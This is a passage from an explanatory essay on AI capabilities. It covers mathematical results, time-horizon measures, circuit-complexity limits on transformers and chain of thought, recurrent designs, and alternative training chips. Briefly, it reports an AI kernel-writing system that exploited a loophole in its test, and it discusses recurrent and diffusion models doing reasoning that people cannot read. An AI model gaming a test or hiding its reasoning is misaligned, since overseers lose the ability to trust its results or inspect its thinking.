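Alpöge contributed to the Jacobian, Navier-Stokes and Riemann results. The number theorist Persiflage can't tell how much of this record reflects Alpöge's skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computation (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). Until other people get similar results with the same models, it is safer to call Alpöge and Claude together superhuman than to call Claude alone superhuman. The invariant subspace proof is better evidence of the model's own ability.

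### Fields where answers are slow to check

Alexandr Wang's inference from the Riemann proof to almost every other field holds only if the ability carries over. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Part of the difference between mathematics and other fields is how long it takes to test an idea. Claude could discard 650 ideas about the zeta function because rejecting each one took only computation. In a laboratory where each test takes three months, 650 failures in a row would take more than 160 years.

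*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) found signs of this bottleneck in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, later stages such as testing and checking hold up the rest. If a scientist can do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours, the gain is about 21%, which is useful but far short of what happened in mathematics. These figures are self-reported and measure how much AI helps people, not how good its ideas are.

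AI has surpassed human experts in some fields outside mathematics where results can be checked quickly against real events. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm paths up to 30% better than official forecasts five days ahead. But that model is a specialized forecaster, not an LLM, and its five-day forecasts can be checked after five days.

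When answers can't be checked, it matters whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, when it can't answer correctly. In its fall 2026 results, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

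Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly instead of declining, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 29% of its answers are false. If the second does this for only 4%, fewer than 3% of its answers are false. The gap between the two rates suggests that LLMs can avoid frequent guessing. But a low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Recalling facts is also easier to test than judging a new hypothesis.

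### How long a task can a model finish?

METR summarizes ability with a time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the person's time, h the horizon, β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ the same function as in Epoch AI's index. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to defeat the model. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program scores them.

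Estimates are lower for messier work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a horizon of only a few hours on that work, even though the agents were newer than Opus 4.6. The two measurements cover different companies' models and different tasks, so they can't be compared precisely. Still, no single task length describes what LLMs can do, since they helped settle a math problem that had been open for 167 years but failed to finish about half of these much shorter tasks without help.

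### Telling broad ability from checkable ability

Researchers could test how much a model's success in mathematics depends on the checker by giving it new problems without access to Lean. The model would give one answer to each problem and estimate how likely it is to be correct, and the researchers would check the answers afterward. If the model did almost as well as before and its confidence matched its accuracy, its own judgment would account for much of its success. A far worse result would mean that much of its earlier success depended on the checker.

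OpenAI's October release is a rough version of this experiment. It contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. An error rate below 1% would be excellent for human mathematicians, but the true rate could be higher, because specialists probably haven't read most of the papers closely. Huiberts, in *This is normal bad work* (2026), also criticizes the papers for failing to credit earlier ideas, which Lean can't detect.

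For other fields, the best evidence would come from having models and leading specialists predict the results of hundreds of planned experiments in biology, economics and psychology, then scoring both once the experiments were finished. Neither side could have learned the results in advance, and over hundreds of predictions luck would mostly cancel out. If models trained mainly on checkable problems beat the specialists in most of these fields, that would be strong evidence that their skill carries over to problems that are harder to check. If they were far ahead in mathematics and only average elsewhere, their advantage would seem to depend on being able to check answers.

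Forecasting experiments still wouldn't test whether a model can choose which experiments are worth doing, lead an organization or negotiate a treaty. To test those abilities, researchers would have to compare many real decisions by people and by models, and wait years for the outcomes. A model could already be better than any person at choosing which drugs to develop, but nobody would know until the clinical trials ended.

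## Does training in parallel limit what a model can compute?

Reasoning models depend on long chains of thought partly because of how GPUs train them. Training is efficient because a transformer computes predictions for every token at once, so the calculation for one token can't use the finished result for another. Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only by going up a layer, so a transformer with 80 layers runs 80 layers in sequence, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A longer text gets more computation in total, but the extra computation runs in parallel.

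The claim that training in parallel limits what a model can compute is precise enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, while most arguments about how GPUs have affected AI are hard to test.

### The limit on a single pass

The theorems classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, and a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some set number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Informally, TC0 contains the problems that enough processors could solve in constant time.

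*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the transformer's numerical precision grows at most with the logarithm of the input length. Real models use a fixed precision, so the result covers them too.

The theorem rules out solving a problem only if the problem lies outside TC0. Nobody has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length, lies outside TC0, so for these problems the limit rests on conjecture. The usual conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe, is that TC0 differs from NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

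Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also raise the possibility that the limit helps models learn by leaving fewer wrong hypotheses to consider, but they have no evidence for it.

### Five balls and a list of swaps

Suppose five balls lie in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps. The question is where each ball ends up.

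| Swap | Arrangement afterward |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 3rd | C B A D E |
| 3rd and 5th | C B E D A |
| 2nd and 4th | C D E B A |

Ball A ends in fifth place. If the first two swaps come in the other order, it ends in third place, so a model can't find the ball's final place just by counting how often each swap occurs.

A parallel computer can still save time by combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. Because the number of rounds grows with the list, a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers. It could combine more swaps per round by memorizing the results, but there are ten possible swaps, so a table for every sequence of k swaps needs 10ᵏ entries.

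Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects is complete for NC1, so *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) and similar work can use it as a stand-in for every other problem in the class. If a shortcut let a fixed number of layers track the balls, a fixed number would be enough for all of NC1, and the conjecture would be false. This begins at five objects for the same algebraic reason that equations of degree five have no general solution in roots. Tracking a single light switch only requires checking whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a fixed-depth circuit can do.

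Versions of the ball problem appear in real tasks, such as tracing a program that swaps the contents of variables, or following a novel whose characters trade coins.

The theorem doesn't specify how long a list has to be before a real model fails. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured this by training transformers of different sizes on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the longest sequence, n, that each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. For models with 6 to 24 layers, the best fit was

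number of layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

By this formula, 16 layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, and each doubling of the list takes about five more layers. Making the layers wider helped far less. In a 6-layer model, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements, so following 100 would take a width of around 840,000, compared with 512 in the deeper models. A company therefore can't easily make up for missing depth by buying more parallel hardware.

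A model with more layers, however, can follow many more rearrangements. If the fit held at 80 layers, a model could follow about a million. But these networks were trained only on this task, and an LLM has to use the same layers for everything it does.

### What chain of thought adds, and what it costs

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so writing it takes a small, fixed amount of work. A list of n swaps then takes n short steps, and in principle the model can handle a list of any length.

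This works for much more than swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that T steps of chain of thought let a fixed-depth transformer compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the paper's experiments on combining rearrangements, transformers without chain of thought either failed or needed many layers, while those with it succeeded with only a few.

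Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the text affects what a model can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can follow the five balls. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The proof idealizes the transformer slightly, but the general conclusion has held up. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, adds that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can carry out any computation.

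Writing out each arrangement takes time. At five tokens per arrangement, 1,000 swaps take 5,000 tokens, or 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. More chips can serve more users, but the model still has to write the lines in order. Some problems take far longer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether a directed path connects two points in a network, the number of steps grows with the square of the input's length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that is on the order of 100 million tokens, or more than 11 days at the same speed.

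An LLM with access to tools wouldn't do either calculation this way. It would write a few lines of code, which an ordinary processor would run almost immediately. The number of tokens needed matters mainly for reasoning that the model can't do by writing a program, where each step takes judgment.

A single pass can also involve many sequential steps, even though the number is limited. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper bound on the longest sequence of simple operations that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform per token. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning raises the bound for the whole answer to about 117 million.

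Many short attempts don't replace one long one. If a model stops partway through the list of swaps and guesses the answer, taking a vote among a thousand such attempts still produces only a guess. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues more generally that it can take exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one, assuming TC0 circuits can't determine whether two points in a network are connected.

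Chain of thought also reduces the advantage of training in parallel, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write each solution before it can train on it. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, but the model writes each attempt one token at a time, so longer attempts take longer.

### Problems that more chips can't speed up

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that the popular state-space models, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC0, even though they carry a memory from token to token. Each new token only multiplies the numbers in the old memory by some factor and then adds to them. A shallow circuit can multiply a long list of factors, and their order doesn't affect the result, whereas the order of swaps does. The simplification that lets a GPU process the whole text at once therefore also stops the model from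 following the balls. In experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers all failed to learn the task with a fixed number of layers, while an older kind of model, a recurrent network, learned it with one layer.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. In an easy Sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many squares independently, but in a hard one each square depends on the others, so extra helpers don't solve it faster even if the total work is the same.

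They use "inherently serial" to mean something stricter than being outside TC0. Tracking the five balls doesn't qualify, because 1,000 swaps can be merged in pairs in only 10 rounds. A better example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off and repeatedly produces a new row from the last. Eight simple rules determine each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. If a standard conjecture is right, there is no general way to compute a distant row without working through nearly all the rows before it. At a microsecond per row, the millionth row takes a second, even with a thousand more chips.

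Liu and colleagues also proved that diffusion models, which revise their output over many rounds, stay within TC0 if the network used in each round does, so working in many steps doesn't always take a model beyond TC0. Like Gwern, they recommend investing in fast serial chips. Gwern also notes that much scientific computing made little use of GPUs for a long time because its most important problems are highly serial.

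The evidence for the hypothesis is stronger for Rule 110 than for the problems people care about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in the worst case even though most instances that come up in practice have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing the exact position of every atom.

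### Looping the same layers

A looped transformer runs tokens through the same layers repeatedly. Each pass still processes all the tokens together, which keeps the GPU busy, but the number of passes can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can follow the balls with a number of passes proportional to log n. A chain of thought of that length wouldn't be enough. For 1,000 swaps, their construction uses ten passes through a block of 8 layers and then 9 final layers, or 89 layers in all. Looped transformers of this kind still can't solve inherently serial problems such as Rule 110 unless the standard conjecture is false.

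Looped models have had mixed results in practice. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes Ouro, a 2025 family of looped language models that went through the full training process and used their parameters two to three times as efficiently as ordinary models. Using fewer parameters doesn't necessarily save computation, because every extra pass repeats the arithmetic. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a case in which training a recurrent model took about as many FLOP as training an ordinary model ten times larger, and calls such models fragile and hard to optimize. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that running more loops when the model is in use doesn't reliably improve its answers. If The Information is right that GPT-6 Astra is looped, OpenAI has overcome enough of these problems to use the method in a leading model.

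### Recurrent layers with a richer memory

Another approach is to let each token do more to the memory than make it fade. In a layer called DeltaNet, each token multiplies the old memory by

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a direction the model chooses and β is a strength. If k has length 1 and points along the difference between two positions, then β = 2 exchanges the contents of those positions exactly, which is the swap in the ball problem. With β below 1, the layer can only shrink what lies along k, and then it can't even tell whether someone has flipped a light switch an odd or even number of times. A small change in the permitted range of one number therefore makes a large difference to what the layer can compute.

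Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, calculated how many more sequential steps the extra ability requires. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a DeltaNet layer needs about three times as many sequential steps as a transformer when run in parallel. A fully nonlinear recurrent network, in which each new memory can depend on the old one in a more complicated way, needs at least 16 to 20 times as many. Their experiments matched the theory. Only the nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether points in a graph were connected. DeltaNet-style layers could learn to multiply a long series of matrices, which transformers and Mamba couldn't do.

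A layer that could solve a problem with the right parameters may still fail to learn it. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent networks to track three objects over 128 steps and tested them on up to 512 steps. A version of DeltaNet with the wider range for β failed to learn the task. A more powerful version, which in theory can solve it exactly, was nearly perfect up to 256 steps and then got worse. Two nonlinear networks stayed at 99.5% or better throughout.

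### Training nonlinear networks on GPUs

Nonlinear recurrent networks are the hardest to train on GPUs, because each step needs the result of the one before. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, describes a way to compute the steps in parallel. The program starts with a guess at the network's memory after every token. It compares each guess with the value the network would compute from the previous guess, then corrects all the guesses together. The corrections follow a linear rule, so the GPU can compute them in parallel, as it does for a state-space model. In the paper's tests, three rounds of correction were always enough. For a text of 4,096 tokens, three rounds take about 36 sequential stages instead of 4,096. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as computing the steps one by one.

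This let Danieli and colleagues train updated versions of two classic recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives their perplexity and the accuracy of small single-layer models on the light-switch problem.

| Design | Perplexity at 7 billion parameters (lower is better) | Light-switch problem, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 51% |
| ParaLSTM | 9.16 | 100% |
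| ParaGRU | 9.19 | 100% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 53% |

The recurrent networks predicted text slightly better than the transformer and solved a problem on which the transformer did little better than chance. But all four large models scored between 23% and 27% on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the comparison provides little evidence about more advanced abilities.

The method is also subject to the parallelism tradeoff. To make the corrections practical to compute, Danieli and colleagues had to let each number in the memory depend only on its own previous value, which removes much of what makes nonlinear networks powerful. And if three rounds are enough, a fairly shallow parallel computation gives the same answer, so the network can't be doing anything inherently serial on those texts. On a problem that needed thousands of serial steps, the guesses should take many more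 rounds to settle, and the speed advantage would shrink or disappear.

Mishra and colleagues keep the serial steps but design each one to suit the GPU. Their layer stores its memory as a grid of numbers, so every step is a small matrix multiplication. Replacing only one layer of an existing hybrid model with theirs slowed training by no more than 6%. In models with 7 billion parameters, hybrids that used their layer throughout had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than comparable DeltaNet hybrids, and using it for only one layer gave similar gains in accuracy.

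They also argue that older nonlinear networks did badly at language because their memories were too small, not because they were nonlinear. A larger memory would have been impractical, partly because the matrix that updates it would no longer fit in the GPU's fastest storage. If they are right, hardware contributed more to the transformer's success over the LSTM than a comparison of FLOP suggests. But the solution also runs on GPUs, so in this case the hardware only delayed a good idea.

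Loops and recurrent layers raise a safety concern because they let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the bound on hidden sequential operations at 21,235 for one Gemma 4 model. For its text-diffusion counterpart, the bound is 608,016 if people can't interpret what passes from one round to the next.

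### What worst-case theorems imply about superintelligence

People also have a limited number of steps for a quick answer. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognizes a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred neural steps in sequence. To work out where the balls end up after 1,000 swaps, people have to go through the list one swap at a time, and most would write down the arrangement as they went, much as an LLM uses a chain of thought. The theorems apply to anything that has to answer in a fixed number of steps, so they can't show that LLMs are less capable than people, let alone that LLMs can't surpass them.

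Bostrom's definition also doesn't require a superintelligence to solve every instance of a hard problem exactly. Some problems are probably outside P, so no chain of thought of reasonable length would solve every instance of them. People and ordinary computers have no general way to solve them either.

The theorems count against a superintelligence that could answer any question instantly if it had enough chips. If a line of thought takes 10 million tokens and no program can shorten it, a model that writes 100 tokens per second needs about 28 hours, however large the data center is. That writing speed is still roughly 30 times as fast as people speak, and a data center can pursue many lines of thought at the same time. Chips that finish each step sooner would make the model faster, which is a reason to build different accelerators but not evidence that GPUs keep models below human ability.

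The theorems also don't cover how many examples a network needs to learn the right parameters. They only describe what it could compute once it has them. Sutskever's objection, that LLMs generalize much worse than people, would be just as serious even if transformers could compute everything in P in a single pass. A chain of thought or a loop can supply serial steps when a model answers a question. But if better learning required the serial training that Gwern describes, neither would help, and dependence on GPUs would be a much bigger obstacle than the TC0 limit.

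## Can frontier models be trained on other chips?

Google trains its leading models without Nvidia's chips. It names its own TPUs as the training hardware in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google trained every earlier Gemini on TPUs too. Dependence on Nvidia is therefore not an absolute limit on LLMs, but it could still be an expensive obstacle for companies without Google's long experience with its own chips.

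### Claude, Trainium and Ascend

Claude is a less clear case than Gemini. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Dylan Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several types of hardware, including TPUs. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Claude runs on over a million Trainium chips, but doesn't give a separate figure for training.

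Serving a model is much easier to move to a new chip than training one. Serving only requires running the finished model forward, and each group of chips can work independently. Training also requires backpropagation, and thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks. A small numerical error that would slightly worsen one answer when serving can build up during training until the loss stops falling.

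Huawei has trained large LLMs on its Ascend chips. In 2025 it reported using 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under half the compute of the example run described earlier. Huawei then used about 6,000 chips to train a model with 718 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token, and reported 30% utilization. It rated this model about equal to DeepSeek-R1, which was strong but no longer the best.

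DeepSeek's own experience was worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but failed to complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for serving. Huawei had software ready to serve DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the day of its release that September, and DeepSeek later designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips, but neither fact shows that DeepSeek has trained a leading model on them.

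Chinese developers also have fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Outsiders can't tell which chips many other models were trained on. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found that few developers disclose their training hardware.

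### How a TPU cluster differs from a GPU cluster

A TPU's 256 by 256 systolic array performs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, but only if the model's matrices fill it. Ibarra, Quilici, Shan and colleagues calculate in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that attention heads 128 numbers wide can use at most half of such an array, and heads 64 wide at most a quarter. A GPU's matrix units work on much smaller blocks, so heads of either width leave little of their capacity unused.

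The networks differ as well. Nvidia's one-hop links connect the 72 GPUs in a large rack, but traffic between racks takes a slower network. Google instead arranges most of its training TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid that also links the chips at opposite edges. In a line of 16 chips, the longest trip is 15 hops, but linking the two ends cuts it to 8. For a torus of 8 by 8 by 16, or 1,024 chips, the longest trip is

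4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

Data may have to make many hops between chips, but the fast links connect up to 9,216 chips in Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU. A developer can therefore spread a very large model over many racks without sending its internal traffic through a slower network. Because users notice the delay from extra hops, Google changed the wiring for its newest serving chip, the TPU 8i, to cut the longest trip from about 16 hops to about 7.

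### What a developer has to change

PyTorch, a framework which Meta developed, works best on Nvidia's GPUs. *Introducing TorchTPU* (TorchTPU Team, 2026) lists serious faults in Google's first way of running PyTorch on TPUs, which dates from 2020. Developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile and then wait a long time for the compiler. They also couldn't run operations one at a time, which is how programmers usually track down a bug.

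In October 2026 Google and Meta released an open-source replacement, TorchTPU. It lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, so in simple cases a developer only has to change "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. The TorchTPU team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run on it. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google has tested training with it on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips.

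Amazon released a similar program for Trainium, TorchNeuron, in the same week. According to *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues, 2026), it supports the second and third generations of the chip and is still a public beta. In its faster, compiled mode, TorchNeuron has to recompile the model for every new input size, according to a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026). Amazon and Hugging Face therefore advise developers to pad their inputs to a few fixed sizes.

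A model that runs on a new chip may still run slowly. The TorchTPU team warns that the one-line change won't reach a TPU's peak speed, because developers often choose a model's dimensions, and how they split it among chips, to suit GPUs. The slowest operations also need kernels written for the TPU. Ibarra and colleagues describe an attention kernel that fetched about 16,000 tokens' worth of data at a time and processed it all at once. This left almost no room in the chip's fast memory to fetch the next block in advance. When engineers had the kernel process about 4,000 tokens at once instead, a small model generated text 49% faster.

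Google put hundreds of hours of such work into Qwen3.5, the first large open model it prepared for the new software. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) reports that the speech-recognition company Deepgram got gains from Trainium2 on particular workloads after months of tuning.

Some faults appear only after a port seems finished. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why some of Claude's answers had become worse over the previous weeks. One cause was a bug in the TPU compiler that produced wrong results when picking out the most probable next tokens. The bug appeared only with certain model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, so engineers had trouble reproducing it. A company that uses three kinds of chip has to look for such bugs on each of them.

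### What a switch saves

Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis measured the cost of serving Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on Ironwood and on two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, using 8-bit numbers on all three. The first column of figures below is for a fast service, and the second is for a slow one that serves more users at once.

| Chip | Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user |
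|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | $0.181 | 9,364 |
| B200 | $0.222 | 8,903 |
| B300 | $0.276 | 8,925 |

In the slow service, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. It produced only about 5% more tokens per chip, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower price. These figures imply that a B200 costs about 43% more per hour than an Ironwood chip in SemiAnalysis's cost model.

This comparison favors Google in some ways. Google's engineers had tuned this model. Nvidia's chips still lead if they use 4-bit numbers, which lower quality somewhat and which Ironwood doesn't support. Nvidia's rack of 72 GB300s also performed about 30% better per dollar at medium response times, even though that test used Google's own low costs for the TPUs. The rack used separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, which the TPU software available to outsiders couldn't yet do well.

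For training, there are cost estimates but no equally direct test. Dylan Patel and colleagues estimate that an outside customer can pay up to 30% less per hour for an Ironwood chip than for Nvidia's GB200, while getting about 10% less peak speed. They give 30% as a typical utilization for training on Nvidia's GPUs. To get the same amount of training per dollar, the TPU would need a utilization of

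30% × 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 23%

智东西 reports up to 52% utilization in a TorchTPU test, but the model had only 8 billion parameters, and small models of a standard design are the easiest to run efficiently.

At equal utilization, the same figures imply a saving of about 22%. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on chips would save $220 million, enough to pay a large porting team, while one that spends $10 million would save $2.2 million, which might pay for a few engineers. Vendor lock-in is therefore much stronger for universities and small companies than for the laboratories that train frontier models.

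A large buyer can benefit from rival chips without switching to them. Dylan Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it used any TPUs, because Nvidia would rather invest in an important customer than lose it to Google.

### Who supplies the world's AI computation

Nvidia remains by far the largest supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that at the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second by number of chips. It also owned more AI computing capacity than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs. Huawei made about 6% of the chips sold in 2025.

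According to quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia supplied about 61% of the new capacity from July to September 2024, Google 13%, AMD 12%, Amazon 10% and Huawei 3%. These figures convert each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s based on its peak speed, ignoring differences in memory and software. The Amazon estimates are especially uncertain.

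Google's share has probably grown since then. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 times as much as two years earlier. Epoch AI finds that total capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year, or a little over sixfold in two years. If both estimates are right, TPUs now make up nearly a quarter of new capacity.

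Nvidia's biggest customers are also ordering their own chips. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said shipments of Ironwood chips for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

### Can AI write the kernels?

Kernels are easy to score automatically, so AI should take over this part of porting early, but its first results were poor. In February 2025 researchers at Stanford released KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write faster versions of 250 pieces of PyTorch code. The best models of the time produced a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. In the same month the Japanese company Sakana AI announced AI-written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, then admitted that its system had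 exploited a loophole in the test.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was more successful. It has Gemini propose changes to a program, scores the results and builds on the best ones. It sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so a large overall gain would require improving many kernels.

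By early 2026 models had become much better at this. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, and reported in *CUDA Agent* (2026) that on the hardest KernelBench tasks its kernels were faster than those from PyTorch's compiler 92% of the time. But these kernels were for Nvidia's GPUs, and models have been trained on far more code for those than for any rival chip.

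A hiring test at Anthropic comes closer to the problem of porting. Applicants had to speed up a program for a simulated chip that resembles a TPU, so they couldn't rely on existing CUDA code. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within the time limit, though people could still do better with unlimited time.

AI has made it easier to port models to other chips, but as of late 2026 it hasn't fully automated the process. The work on Qwen3.5 still took those hundreds of hours of engineering time. Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon's new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) describes an evaluation process driven by AI agents, which helps with the tedious job of checking that models run correctly. Diagnosing faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together is harder to automate, because each test is expensive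 and the cause may be in the network or a single bad chip.

Vendor lock-in would therefore raise costs and cause delays for the companies most likely to build superintelligence, rather than stop them. If Nvidia stopped improving its chips, Google could continue without it, and Anthropic could shift more work to the TPUs and Trainium chips it already uses. Smaller laboratories would have more trouble, but AI-written kernels should help them most because they have the fewest engineers to spare.

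### A chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which chip makers normally cut into dozens of processors. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them, and can read that memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. This largely removes the memory delay that limits how fast a GPU can generate text for one user. In February 2026 OpenAI began serving a small coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras machines at more than 1,000 tokens per second.

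The main obstacle is memory capacity. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and would fill 32 wafers before the system stored any conversations. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3, because the system must also store the corrections to the parameters and several running averages. That would fill more than 1,000 wafers. Cerebras avoids this by keeping the parameters in separate memory and streaming them to the wafer one layer at a time.

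By the end of 2025, developers had used Cerebras machines to train models of up to about 70 billion parameters, including the Arabic model Jais 2. In 2024, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories began training a trillion-parameter model on a single machine, but this was a demonstration and didn't produce a finished model.

A wafer-scale chip still multiplies matrices, so it can run a transformer without changes to the model's design. It also removes the hardware lottery's bias against irregular pruning, because its cores can skip individual zeros.

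Groq also keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, but spreads them across many small chips. Each of its first chips held only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needed more than 300 of them. Peake reports that Nvidia absorbed Groq in a $20 billion deal. A new type of chip that reduces dependence on GPUs can therefore still increase dependence on Nvidia.

### A model built into the chip

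The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to load them. Its first product, announced in February 2026, runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, at about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Taalas stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits and concedes that this lowers the quality of the answers.

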